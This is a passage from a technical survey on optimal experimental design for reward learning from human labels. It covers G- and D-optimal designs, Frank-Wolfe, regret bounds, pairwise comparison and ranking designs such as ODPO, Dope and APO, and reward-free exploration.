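So there is always a way to spread the labels that gives every candidate a variance factor of at most d, whether there are a hundred candidates or a billion. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook on problems where a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's reward, add that some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 distinct candidates. (The 1960 paper's general bound allows one more.)

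The proof is short. The average variance factor under ρ is always exactly d, because

Σ ρ(φ) · φᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ = trace(V(ρ)⁻¹V(ρ)) = d

The largest factor can't be smaller than the average, so no design gets it below d. Now take a D-optimal design and shift a tiny share of the labels to some candidate φ, shrinking all the other shares in proportion. The logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate

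φᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ − d

If a design maximizes the determinant, no candidate can have a variance factor above d, because moving a small share of the labels to that candidate would increase the determinant. The design is therefore G-optimal. Conversely, if no factor exceeds d, no small shift of labels increases the determinant. Because the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of ρ, a design that no small shift improves maximizes the determinant.

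Under an optimal design, the factors average d and none exceeds d, so every candidate that gets labels has a factor of exactly d. The vectors x with xᵀV(ρ)⁻¹x ≤ d form the smallest ellipsoid centred on zero that contains all the candidates, and the labelled candidates lie on its surface. The design therefore puts its labels on extreme candidates, regardless of how common they are. In the example, the design would be the same with 98 million ordinary answers as with 98.

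The number of distinct candidates is limited because V(ρ) is symmetric and so has only d(d+1)/2 free entries. If ρ puts weight on more candidates than that, one can shift weight among them, without changing V(ρ), until one of them has no weight left.

The theorem also makes designs easy to check. Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommend guessing the form of the optimal design, maximizing the determinant within that form, then checking that no candidate has a factor above d. If the largest factor is g, the design needs at most g/d times as many labels as an optimal design to give the same guarantee for every candidate.

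These guarantees don't help if every answer has its own feature, because d then equals the number of answers. The G-optimal design is uniform in that case (*Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, 2021).

### Computing a design and rounding it

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds a near-optimal design by repeatedly moving labels to the least certain candidate. It starts from any design that covers every direction, such as the uniform one, and repeats these steps:

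1. Compute the variance factor of every candidate and find the largest, g.
2. Stop if g is close enough to d.
3. Otherwise, multiply all shares by 1 − γ and add γ to the share of the candidate with the largest factor, where γ = (g/d − 1)/(g − 1).

This value of γ increases the determinant most. In the example, the uniform design has g = 50 and d = 2, so γ is 24/49. The first step raises the share of labels on unusual answers from 0.02 to exactly 0.5, and the algorithm is done.

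With more features it takes more steps, but not very many. Jamieson (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proves that as long as g is above 2d, each step increases the logarithm of the determinant by at least 1/8. Since that logarithm has a maximum, g must eventually fall to 2d. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a better bound. Starting from the uniform design on N candidates, reaching g ≤ (1 + ε)d takes a number of steps at most proportional to d log log N + d/ε. For a million candidates, log log N is only 2.6. Each step must still go through every candidate, and Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that the methods for infinite sets are heavier and less practical.

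There is little reason to compute the design exactly. Stopping at g = 2d makes the worst standard error at most 41% larger than under the optimal design, and doubling the number of labels would offset that increase. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* uses Frank-Wolfe in this way to pick its answer pairs.

An optimal design gives each answer a share of the labels, which may not be a whole number of labels. If an answer's optimal share is 0.013 and there are 100 labels, it should get 1.3 of them. The simplest fix is to round every number up, which adds at most one label for each distinct candidate. With 10 features, that is at most 55 extra labels. With 1,000 features, it could be 500,500, which might be more than the whole budget.

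Several methods avoid this. Frank-Wolfe with a careful starting point reaches g ≤ 2d while using a number of distinct candidates roughly proportional to d, up to a tiny log log d factor. Fiez and colleagues describe rounding procedures that lose at most a fraction ε of the design's quality once the number of labels exceeds a constant times d/ε². (Finding the very best whole-number design is computationally hard, but nobody needs the very best one.)

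Drawing the labels at random from ρ is simpler still. Fiez and colleagues caution that a random sample can differ significantly from the design it came from. But in the experiments of *Refined bounds for randomized experimental design* (2020), random draws from a G-optimal design found the best option about as quickly as a greedy whole-number method in low dimensions, and faster on average as the dimension grew. In the two-kind example, 100 random draws from the even split put between 40 and 60 labels on the unusual answers about 96% of the time, which keeps the standard error between 0.13 and 0.16. Random drawing is riskier when the number of labels is not much larger than d, because some direction may get almost none.

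### From the design to regret

With a linear reward, a policy's value is θᵀφ_π, where φ_π is again its average feature vector. The variance factor is a convex function of φ, so the factor of an average is never larger than the average of the factors. If ρ is G-optimal over state-action pairs, every pair has a factor of at most d, and then

φ_πᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ_π ≤ d for every policy π

No one has to enumerate the policies. In the earlier case of twenty states and ten actions, a design over the 200 state-action pairs covers all 10²⁰ policies. (It does assume that people can label any pair directly, and that the developer can work out which states a policy visits.)

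Write Ĵ(π) for the value of π under the learned reward, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest Ĵ. Its regret splits into three parts:

Reg(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle part is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. So regret is at most twice the largest error |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| over the policies considered, and we still need to bound this error.

Suppose first that there is a finite list of M policies, written down before labelling. Each estimate has a variance of at most σ²d/n. For normal noise, or any noise with similarly thin tails, all M errors are below σ√(2d · log(2M/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. Hence

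Reg(π̂) ≤ 2σ · √(2d · log(2M/δ) / n)

and a regret of at most ε requires

n ≥ 8σ²d · log(2M/δ) / ε²

labels, plus a few for rounding. The length of the list enters only through its logarithm.

To cover all policies, one can apply the same bound to the N candidates instead, replacing M with N. If every candidate's predicted reward is within ε/2 of the truth, every policy's predicted value is too, because a policy's value is an average of candidate rewards. This works well for 200 state-action pairs but less well for language models, where the number of possible answers grows exponentially with answer length.

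A bound that doesn't depend on the number of candidates comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which separates the policy from the error in the weights:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √(φ_πᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ_π) · √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(ρ)(θ̂ − θ))

The design keeps the first factor below √d. The second doesn't involve the policy at all. With normal noise, its square times n/σ² is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, so it is typically about d. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy at once then satisfies

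Reg(π̂) ≤ 2σ · √(d/n) · (√d + √(2 log(1/δ)))

which takes

n ≥ 4σ²d · (√d + √(2 log(1/δ)))² / ε²

labels. For many features this grows like d², where the bound for a fixed list grows like d.

The table gives the labels needed to keep regret below 0.1 with 95% probability when d = 10 and σ = 1.

| What the guarantee covers | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| A list of 1,000 policies | 85,000 |
| All 10²⁰ deterministic policies, listed one by one | 398,000 |
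| All policies, through 200 state-action pairs | 72,000 |
| All policies, for any number of candidates | 126,000 |

The label counts are large partly because the noise is ten times the tolerated regret. Cutting the noise to a third, or tolerating three times as much regret, would reduce them by a factor of nine. The number of features is harder to reduce. The last layer of a language model often supplies several thousand, and with 1,000 the last row already becomes 464 million labels. At Lambert's estimate of the cost of human feedback, no one could afford enough labels for this guarantee. Classical design is therefore most useful for rewards with few features, or for ranking candidates for labelling when the budget is much too small to obtain the guarantee.

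A better proof could not remove the d², because some problems require that many labels. Suppose each candidate has d features that are each +1 or −1, and every combination is available. The best candidate matches the sign of every weight, so finding it requires learning d signs. Under any design, the least-squares estimate of each weight has a standard error of at least σ/√n. If every true weight has size σ/√n, even the best design gets each sign wrong with probability 16%. Each wrong sign adds 2σ/√n to the regret, so the expected regret is about 0.32 · dσ/√n. Keeping this below ε requires a number of labels proportional to d²/ε². Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a similar lower bound for learners that use earlier results to choose each action. On this kind of problem, the total regret over n rounds is at least a constant times d√n for some weights.

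With a G-optimal design, the plain optimizer has the same worst-case guarantee as the pessimistic one. Pessimism helps most when some policies are much more uncertain than π*, but a G-optimal design puts the same upper bound on every policy's uncertainty.

Jamieson also covers the case where prompts arrive at random, the developer picks which of several listed policies answers, and no features connect the answers. Some mixture Q of the listed policies then ensures that

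average over prompts x of 1/Q(π(x) | x) ≤ number of possible answers

for every policy π on the list, where Q(π(x) | x) is the chance that the mixture gives the same answer as π. This is the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem with the number of answers in place of d. For four answers it's a useful guarantee, but for free text it is vacuous.

### When only differences matter

A G-optimal design makes every reward estimate accurate, but choosing a policy only requires knowing which policy is better. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) gives this as a reason for using a different design.

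Let Δ = φ_π* − φ_π. As shown earlier, π can overtake π* only if the error in their estimated difference is at least Reg(π). The variance of that error is (σ²/n) · ΔᵀV(ρ)⁻¹Δ. So with M policies, all the bad ones lose to π* with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ 2σ² · log(M/δ) · max ΔᵀV(ρ)⁻¹Δ / Reg(π)²

where the maximum is over the bad policies. This is the squared-error coverage condition again, with 2σ² · log(M/δ)/n as the squared error ε². The best design makes the largest ratio as small as possible, as Fiez and colleagues' ideal allocation does. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, had already used the same ratio to define how hard it is to find the best option.

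Since the designer doesn't know π* or the regrets, Soare and colleagues consider the *XY-optimal* design, which drops the regrets and minimizes the largest variance factor over the differences between all pairs of candidates:

choose ρ to minimize max (φ − φ′)ᵀV(ρ)⁻¹(φ − φ′)

XY-optimality is only a modest improvement on G-optimality in the worst case. Under a G-optimal design, every difference has a factor of at most 4d, by the triangle inequality. Under any design, the difference between two independent draws from ρ has an average factor of at least 2(d − 1), so the largest factor is at least that. When people can label the same candidates that the policy chooses from, switching from G to XY therefore reduces the worst-case factor by at most a little more than half if d is large. XY-optimal designs are also harder to compute. *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear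 Bandits* reports a fast convergence guarantee for G-optimal designs but only heuristics for XY-optimal ones in general, though the problem is convex and general-purpose solvers apply.

Dividing by the regret can make a much bigger difference. Soare and colleagues simulated d candidates that each have a single, different feature, plus one more that is nearly identical to the best. The true reward is twice the first feature, so the best candidate earns 2 and the nearly identical one earns 0.0001 less. These two differ almost entirely in the second feature, so the quickest way to tell them apart is to label the candidate that has only that feature, even though it earns nothing. A designer who knew the true reward would put nearly all the labels there, but the G- and XY-optimal designs keep labelling all d directions. As d grew from 2 to 10, these fixed designs needed more and more labels, while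 the number hardly changed for the design based on the true reward or for a version that worked in phases.

A factor of about d is also the most that a G-optimal design can lose. Under a G-optimal design ρ, every candidate has a variance factor of at most d, so (φᵀw)² ≤ d · wᵀV(ρ)w for every vector w. Averaging this over any other design ρ′ gives wᵀV(ρ′)w ≤ d · wᵀV(ρ)w. The variance factor in any direction is therefore at most d times larger under ρ than under ρ′, even if ρ′ was chosen with knowledge of the true reward. Soare and colleagues state that the XY-optimal design may be arbitrarily better than the G-optimal one, but for exact designs the advantage can't exceed this factor. In some of Fiez and colleagues' examples, every fixed design loses about that much, so no other fixed design can guarantee a much smaller loss.

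The simulation is less worrying when the goal is bounded regret, because most of the labels are again needed only to find the exact best candidate. A developer who accepts a regret of 0.0001 only has to rule out candidates that lose by 2, which doesn't take many labels.

Someone who needs to find the exact best option can save labels by adapting to earlier answers, but only in batches. The usual error bounds for least squares assume that earlier labels don't influence which later ones are collected. The standard bound that allows a new choice after every label is wider by a factor of about √d, so it requires about d times as many labels, which can cancel the whole gain from adapting. The algorithms of Fiez and colleagues, Soare and colleagues, and Lattimore and Szepesvári therefore work in rounds and keep the design fixed within each round.

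Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply the same idea to human comparisons. They object that the G- and D-optimal designs in recent work on preference data depend only on the width of a confidence interval. If the interval for the difference between two answers is wide but lies entirely above zero, it is already clear which answer is better, and people need not compare them again. Their criterion divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward difference, so most of the labels go to near-ties. This suits their goal of predicting the preferred answer in every pair. For reducing regret, most of that labeling is wasted, because mistaking one of two nearly equal answers for the better one adds almost no regret. Zhao and Jun consider regret flawed because it doesn't measure whether a reward model can rank the second- and third-best answers.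 That ranking does matter if the developer plans to reuse the reward model on other candidates.

### Labelling one set and choosing from another

A developer can collect labels on one set of items and choose from a different set. Fiez and colleagues call such designs *transductive* and give the example of a bartender who lets a customer taste affordable whiskies to work out which expensive one to recommend. The criterion stays the same, except that V(ρ) comes from the cheap whiskies and the differences Δ come from the expensive ones. Similarly, drug researchers can run laboratory tests on doses that no patient will ever take, because extreme doses give more information about the weights.

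Choosing a policy is already a transductive problem, because people label single answers while the developer chooses between averages over many answers. This can make the problem much easier than the worst-case factor of 4d suggests. In the example of ordinary and unusual answers, if every policy under consideration gives an unusual answer at most 10% of the time, the feature vectors of any two policies differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. With 100 labels split evenly between the two types, the estimated difference between two policies then has a standard error of at most 0.02, compared with 0.07 under uniform sampling. If a policy could give unusual answers every time, the standard error with an even split could reach 0.2.

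## How does the design change when people compare answers?

Classical design assumes that people score one candidate at a time and that every score is equally noisy. Comparisons break both assumptions, because each label concerns two answers and its noise depends on their rewards. The designer can easily handle the first change by using differences between feature vectors instead of the vectors themselves. The second is harder to handle, because the best labelling distribution depends on the reward that the labels are used to estimate.

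### The information in one comparison

Suppose a person compares answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, and write z = φ(y₁) − φ(y₂) for the difference between their feature vectors. With a linear reward, the reward difference is zᵀθ, and under the Bradley-Terry model the person prefers y₁ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵀθ))

Let w be 1 if the person prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the weights θ is then w · log p + (1 − w) · log(1 − p). Since p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as zᵀθ changes, the derivatives with respect to θ are

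first derivative: (w − p) z

second derivative: −p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, and therefore how precisely the label determines the weights. Its negative, p(1 − p)zzᵀ, is the *information* in the comparison. Let ρ be the distribution of labels over pairs and H(ρ, θ) the average information under ρ. With n labels and n large, the variance of an estimated reward difference is about

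(1/n) · zᵀH(ρ, θ)⁻¹z

This is the formula for scores, with H in place of V. One comparison gives about as much information as one direct score of the reward difference whose noise has a standard deviation of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Reward difference | Chance that the better answer wins | p(1 − p) | Equivalent noise of a direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 2.3 |
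| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 12.3 |

A comparison with a near-certain outcome reveals little about the size of the reward difference, which the reward model needs to predict which answer people will prefer in other pairs. This is why Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, object to comparing a carefully chosen answer with a random one, since the labeler will almost always prefer the carefully chosen one.

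The information also includes the factor zzᵀ, so near-ties aren't necessarily the best choice. Comparing two answers with the same features gives no information, even though they are exactly tied. If the answers vary in a single feature with weight θ, and the designer can choose pairs with any difference z, the information z²p(1 − p) is largest when zθ is about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

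The pairing of answers also matters, not just how often each answer appears. In the four-answer example, suppose half the labels compare A with B and the other half compare C with D. Each answer appears equally often, but the labels contain no information about whether A is better than C.

### A design that needs the answer in advance

In the one-feature case, the best z is 2.4 if θ is 1 and 0.48 if θ is 5. A designer who assumes θ is 1 when it is 5 picks pairs so lopsided that each label carries about 1/500 of the information it could.

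The usual way out is to ignore p(1 − p) when choosing the pairs and pay for it in the guarantee. If no two answers differ in reward by more than B, then 1/(p(1 − p)) is never larger than

κ = exp(B) + 2 + exp(−B)

So H(ρ, θ) is at least V(ρ)/κ, where V(ρ) is now the average of zzᵀ. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, applied to the vectors z, some ρ keeps zᵀV(ρ)⁻¹z at or below d for every pair. The same ρ keeps zᵀH(ρ, θ)⁻¹z at or below κd, whatever the true weights are.

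Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, no design can bring the largest value of zᵀH⁻¹z below 4d, even with full knowledge of θ. Ignoring the reward therefore multiplies the number of labels by at most κ/4. This bound is 2.4 if rewards differ by at most 2, 38 if they differ by up to 5, and about 5,500 if they differ by up to 10. A fixed design is a good choice when the candidates are of broadly similar quality, but it can be a bad one when the pool mixes excellent answers with gibberish.

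### Choosing every pair before anyone answers

The method in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ODPO, takes this route:

1. The starting model writes K answers to each of N prompts. Typical datasets have 1,000 to 100,000 prompts and a dozen or a few dozen answers to each. A fixed network turns every answer into d numbers.
2. The designer computes the difference z for every pair of answers to the same prompt. With 10,000 prompts and ten answers each, that makes 450,000 pairs.
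3. Frank-Wolfe finds a distribution over these pairs whose largest variance factor is at most (1 + ε)d.
4. With a budget of T labels, a pair with share ρ(z) gets T · ρ(z) labels, rounded up.
5. People label all the pairs, and the developer fits the weights once, by maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large weights. If the fitted weights are longer than 1, a further step moves them back to length 1 or less.
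6. For each prompt, the fitted reward picks the best answer on the list.

Step 4 needs care because the algorithm starts Frank-Wolfe from the uniform distribution, which normally leaves a tiny weight on every pair. Rounding up would then give all 450,000 pairs at least one label. To avoid this, a developer has to drop the tiny weights or start from a small set of pairs.

ODPO's measure of success is the *simple regret*, which is the loss on the worst prompt:

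max over prompts x of [ r(x, best listed answer) − r(x, chosen answer) ]

This is stricter than average regret, since one bad prompt is enough to make it large. It doesn't count the quality of the answers people see while labelling, because rating two bad answers harms nobody.

The feature vectors and the true weights all have length at most 1, so the regret can't exceed 2. If T is at least d² and the design is within a factor of 3/2 of optimal, the expected regret is at most

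30 · (d + 2)/√T · √log((4T + 1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√T

If d is at least 16 and T is at least d², then for any method that labels T pairs, some lists of answers and some true weights make the regret at least d · e⁻⁵/(4√T). The proof of this lower bound again uses a reward whose d weights each have an unknown sign. The upper and lower bounds both shrink like d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, so a different choice of pairs can't improve the worst-case rate by more than that factor.

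The constants, however, differ by a factor of nearly 18,000. With 16 features and a million comparisons, the paper's regret bound at 95% confidence is 1.76, barely below the trivial bound of 2. The large-sample variance formula gives a regret of at most about 0.08 for the same design. The method is therefore probably much better than its guarantee, but the paper contains no experiments to confirm this.

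One of the constants depends on the reward range. All lengths are at most 1, so rewards differ by at most 2 and p(1 − p) is at least 0.1. This contributes a factor of 10 to the bound on the error in the weights, and the step that shortens the weights doubles it to 20. If rewards could differ by 5, the same argument would give a factor of about 300.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee only covers picking the best answer on each list. A language model trained on the fitted reward can write answers that weren't on any list. In the four-answer example, a list of ten answers from the current model leaves out C 90% of the time. Linear features help if the lists for other prompts contain similar answers. But if the difference between a new answer and a listed one is in the same direction as the difference between a labelled pair and three times as large, its variance factor can be nine times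 the pair's. If the difference is in a direction that the labelled pairs don't cover, there is no bound.

The paper proves a related impossibility result for prompts that arrive one at a time, where the designer must choose a pair of answers from each prompt before seeing the next. Suppose the answers to every prompt but the last differ only in the first feature, and the answers to the last prompt differ only in the second. Only one noisy comparison then gives evidence about the second weight, so the worst-case regret stays above a constant no matter how many prompts came before. Collecting the whole pool first avoids this problem for prompts in the pool, but not for prompts that users send later.

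### Ranking several answers at once

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extend the design to the case where people rank a list of K answers. They assume the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks a favourite from the list, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

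The designer now chooses lists instead of pairs. Let Aᵢ be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences of all K(K − 1)/2 pairs on list i, and let V(ρ) be the average of AᵢAᵢᵀ. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a matrix version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. Maximizing the determinant of V(ρ) also minimizes the largest total variance factor of any list,

max over lists i of trace(AᵢᵀV(ρ)⁻¹Aᵢ)

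and the minimum is again d. Some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 lists. The proof follows the original one, with traces in place of single variance factors.

Their algorithm, Dope, computes this design, draws n lists from it, has people rank them and fits the weights once. Like ODPO, it drops the terms that depend on the unknown weights, which gives a worse constant. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit when K = 2. They too assume weights and features of length at most 1, so this result fits the small loss calculated above.

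With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors of the estimated reward differences, summed over all pairs on the worst list, are at most of order

K⁶ · (d² + d · log(1/δ)) / n

The factor K⁶ is odd, because a ranking of five answers contains more information than a comparison of two. It comes partly from an earlier error bound by Zhu and colleagues, which Mukherjee and colleagues think may be loose in K. They also bound the expected number of pairs in the wrong order by the sum, over all pairs, of

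exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d)

where Δ is the pair's reward difference and C is a constant. This falls exponentially with n, but it is vacuous until n exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ². There is no matching lower bound, and they say that their design may not be optimal for ranking.

The tests used simulated rankings. The first used 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, with two answers each and 36 features. A linear reward was fitted to the real labels, and new labels were drawn from it. Dope needed 300 comparisons to reach the ranking error that the best alternatives, including uniform sampling, reached with 1,000. On another dataset, Nectar, with five answers per question, Dope needed 150 rounds where the method of Das and colleagues needed 500. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because the rival method was run on single pairs, and ranking five answers is more work than comparing two.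 In both tests the true reward was exactly linear in the features, which is the most favourable case for any of these designs.

### Choosing pairs as the labels come in

Das and colleagues use the labels collected so far to choose the next pair. They first show how sampling prompts uniformly can fail. Suppose there are N prompts with two answers each. For all but one prompt, the feature difference between the better and the worse answer is (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α · (1/2, √3/2), so the better answer scores α/2 higher on every prompt.

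If T is much smaller than N, uniform sampling will probably miss the odd prompt. With α = 2 · log(N − 1), people will almost certainly prefer the better answer every time. Maximum likelihood, with the length of the weights limited to α, then returns (α, 0). These weights rank the answers correctly on all the ordinary prompts but reverse the order on the odd one, for a loss of α/2. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. One label on the odd prompt would almost certainly have prevented the error.

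The regret that Das and colleagues describe as constant is constant only on the worst prompt. With N = 10,000 and T = 100, the loss on the odd prompt is 9.2, but the average over all prompts is less than 0.001. The example is a good reason to look at the features before choosing prompts, but it doesn't show that uniform sampling usually produces a bad policy.

Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), repeats three steps:

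1. Fit the weights θ̂ to all labels so far.
2. Add up the information p(1 − p)zzᵀ of the past comparisons, using θ̂ to compute p, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix. Call the result H.
3. Ask for a label on the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, over all prompts and all pairs of answers.

This resembles Frank-Wolfe, except that each step uses up a real label. At the end, APO averages the estimates from all rounds and picks the best answer to each prompt according to that average.

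The regret on the worst prompt is at most of order d · √(κ/T), up to logarithms and powers of the largest possible length of the weights. An earlier method by Viraj Mehta and colleagues, which chose the second answer at random, had a bound proportional to κ instead of √κ. A κ of 150 therefore multiplies the number of labels needed to guarantee a given regret by 150 under the newer bound and by 22,500 under the earlier one. Das and colleagues believe that √κ is unavoidable when regret is measured in rewards instead of winning probabilities.

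Adapting the design to the labels does not improve on ODPO's rate of d/√T. The better dependence on κ isn't really due to adapting either, since the large-sample formula gives √κ for a fixed design too. The ODPO paper also argues that labelers can't realistically answer one question at a time while an algorithm waits to pick the next.

For their experiments, Das and colleagues switched to batches and replaced H with the plain sum of zzᵀ, which takes less computation to update. This sum doesn't involve the labels, so as long as the features stay fixed, the practical version of APO could choose all its pairs before anyone answers, as ODPO does.

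In the first test, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, chosen by APO, than on 40% chosen at random. A policy trained on 10% chosen by APO beat one trained on the random 40% in 60% of cases. The second test used Anthropic's dataset and the small model Gemma 2B, with another reward model as the source of true rewards. APO again won 60% to 40%, this time with 2,000 labels for each method. However, Das and colleagues had built the training set with more near-ties than the original data so that careful selection would matter.

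### When the order is already clear

All these methods depend only on the width of confidence intervals, even though, as Zhao and Jun object, a wide interval may already exclude zero. Their alternative starts from the condition for getting a pair's order right, which is that the error in zᵀθ̂ must be smaller than |zᵀθ*|, where θ* is the true weight vector. The error is roughly proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z/n), so the best design solves

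choose ρ to minimize max over pairs z of √(zᵀH(ρ, θ*)⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ*|

The square of the minimum, ρ*, is roughly the number of labels needed, apart from constants and logarithms.

The four-answer example shows how much this goal differs from achieving low regret. C and D are equally bad, so no number of labels can determine their order, and the theory therefore has to exclude exact ties. Even without that pair, ρ* is at least 400, because A and B differ by only 0.1. The best design for this goal uses about 97% of the labels to compare A with B, more than the 92% that ordinary sampling wastes on that pair. A developer who accepts a regret of 0.1 only has to establish that A is better than C and D. Splitting the labels evenly between those two comparisons reduces the quantity corresponding to ρ* to about 10.

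Since θ* is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds, much like the one by Fiez and colleagues. It starts with a G-optimal design and then drops pairs from round to round as their order becomes clear. When no pairs remain, people label the whole collection of pairs from these rounds a second time, because the error bound for the final fit requires a fixed design.

Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels is at most proportional to ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus the cost of the warm-up and of keeping the estimates stable. They also prove a lower bound of

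8κ_B · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ))

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and κ_B is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the reward range permits. So ρ* captures the difficulty of the task well when rewards differ little, and less well as the range grows.

The extra terms are large. For 100 pairs with 15 features, reward differences up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires more than six million labels for the warm-up alone. The version that Zhao and Jun tested on simulated data of this size used 75 labels.

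They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which always labels the pair with the largest

D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|

where D(z) is half the width of the confidence interval. This is how much D(z) would have to shrink for the interval to exclude zero. If one pair has an estimated difference of 2 ± 1.5 and another 0.1 ± 0.4, a rule based on width picks the first. The greedy rule picks the second, because the first interval already lies above zero.

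The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than APO. Suppose there are d pairs, each with its own feature, and the reward difference is a small ε for the last pair and 1 for the others. APO spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them to get every order right, up to logarithms. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, APO needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants.

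On Anthropic's dataset, Zhao and Jun used fixed features from the model Gemma 2 and added labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than random sampling, APO, a D-optimal rule and two other methods. The D-optimal rule did well early but then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, started slowly but nearly caught up.

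Choosing only near-ties to label can give poor results. In the simulated data, 40 of the 100 pairs were near-ties that differed from one another in very few directions. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on them and learned little about the other directions, so it left many easy pairs unsettled. The round-based algorithm settled more pairs than each of the five alternatives, at about 10,000 labels and at 20,000.

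Another test came closer to measuring regret. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Qwen2.5-7B generated eight answers, the learned reward selected one, and two larger reward models evaluated the choice. The greedy rule beat every alternative at all three label budgets, but its lead over the D-optimal rule was small, and some confidence intervals included zero. Choosing among eight answers also optimizes the reward much less strongly than training a policy against it. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it, and suggest designing the labels directly for that language model's performance.

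## How are queries chosen when states must first be reached?

The designs so far can put any share of the labels on any candidate. A language model can be made to produce any answer on a list, but a robot has to reach a state before anyone can judge what it does there. If every visit gets one label, the labelling distribution ρ can only be a mixture of the visit distributions of policies the robot can run.

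### What a mixture of policies can cover

Suppose a robot can go down a corridor or try a door to a storeroom. The door jams 95% of the time, leaving the robot in the corridor. People score the room where it ends up, and each room has its own feature. A G-optimal design would split the labels evenly between the two rooms, but even a robot that always tries the door reaches the storeroom only 5% of the time. The storeroom's variance factor is therefore at least 20, compared with 2 under the even split. With 100 labels and noise with standard deviation 1, the standard error of the storeroom's estimated reward is at least 0.45 instead of 0.14.

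This does limited harm because no policy can visit the storeroom more than 5% of the time. The policy that always tries the door and the policy that never tries it have average feature vectors that differ by only 0.05 in each coordinate. The estimated difference between their values has a standard error of 0.023, compared with 0.010 under the even split.

In the general case too, having to navigate to states doesn't worsen the worst-case guarantee for policies, only the one for single states. Applied to the policies' average feature vectors φ_π, the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem shows that some mixture of policies gives every φ_π a variance factor of at most d. Labelling the individual states and actions that these policies visit can only lower these factors, because the average of φφᵀ under a policy is never smaller than φ_πφ_πᵀ.

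The difficulty is finding the mixture, which requires knowing where each policy leads. Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*, show how to find a good one without knowing the transitions in advance. Their learner runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on an artificial reward, chosen so that maximizing it collects the data the design needs. It works in rounds, like the algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, and drops policies that are clearly worse. For a task of H steps, the number of episodes is at most proportional, up to powers of H and logarithms, to d + log(1/δ) times the sum over steps of

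min over exploration policies, max over π, of φ_πᵀV⁻¹φ_π / max(Reg(π), ε)²

where φ_π and V refer to a single step. Policies with large regret again need less accuracy. The total never exceeds order d²H⁶/ε², and on one family of problems it is smaller by a factor of d than for any algorithm that tries to earn high reward while it learns.

In that setting, the agent observes a numerical reward at every step at no extra cost. Human labels are much more expensive than robot steps, which suggests a different approach. The robot could try the door 1,000 times, reaching the storeroom about 50 times, and people could then score those 50 visits and 50 visits to the corridor. The labels would still follow the even split, but the robot would have to run 900 episodes that nobody labels.

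With a simulator, one can also change the environment. *CRED* (2026) chooses both the parameters that determine how actions lead to states and the pair of trajectories to compare, to make each comparison more informative. In the example, this could mean unjamming the door.

### Exploring before anyone gives a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the general version of exploring first, in which the learner explores without seeing any reward, then stops interacting with the environment and computes a policy within ε of optimal for whatever reward it receives. With S states, A actions and episodes of length H, a number of episodes of order S²A/ε², times a power of H, is enough for any number of rewards chosen later. The factor S²A arises because each of the S·A state-action pairs has its own probabilities for S possible next states. The paper also proves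 a nearly matching lower bound.

The learner can explore efficiently by using its uncertainty as a temporary reward. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) does this for tasks whose transitions are linear in the features, so the agent seeks out states where it can't yet predict what its actions will do. Such structure is necessary in large environments. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a proof that if only the optimal value function is linear in the features, reward-free exploration can need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon H.

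### Kong and Yang's algorithm

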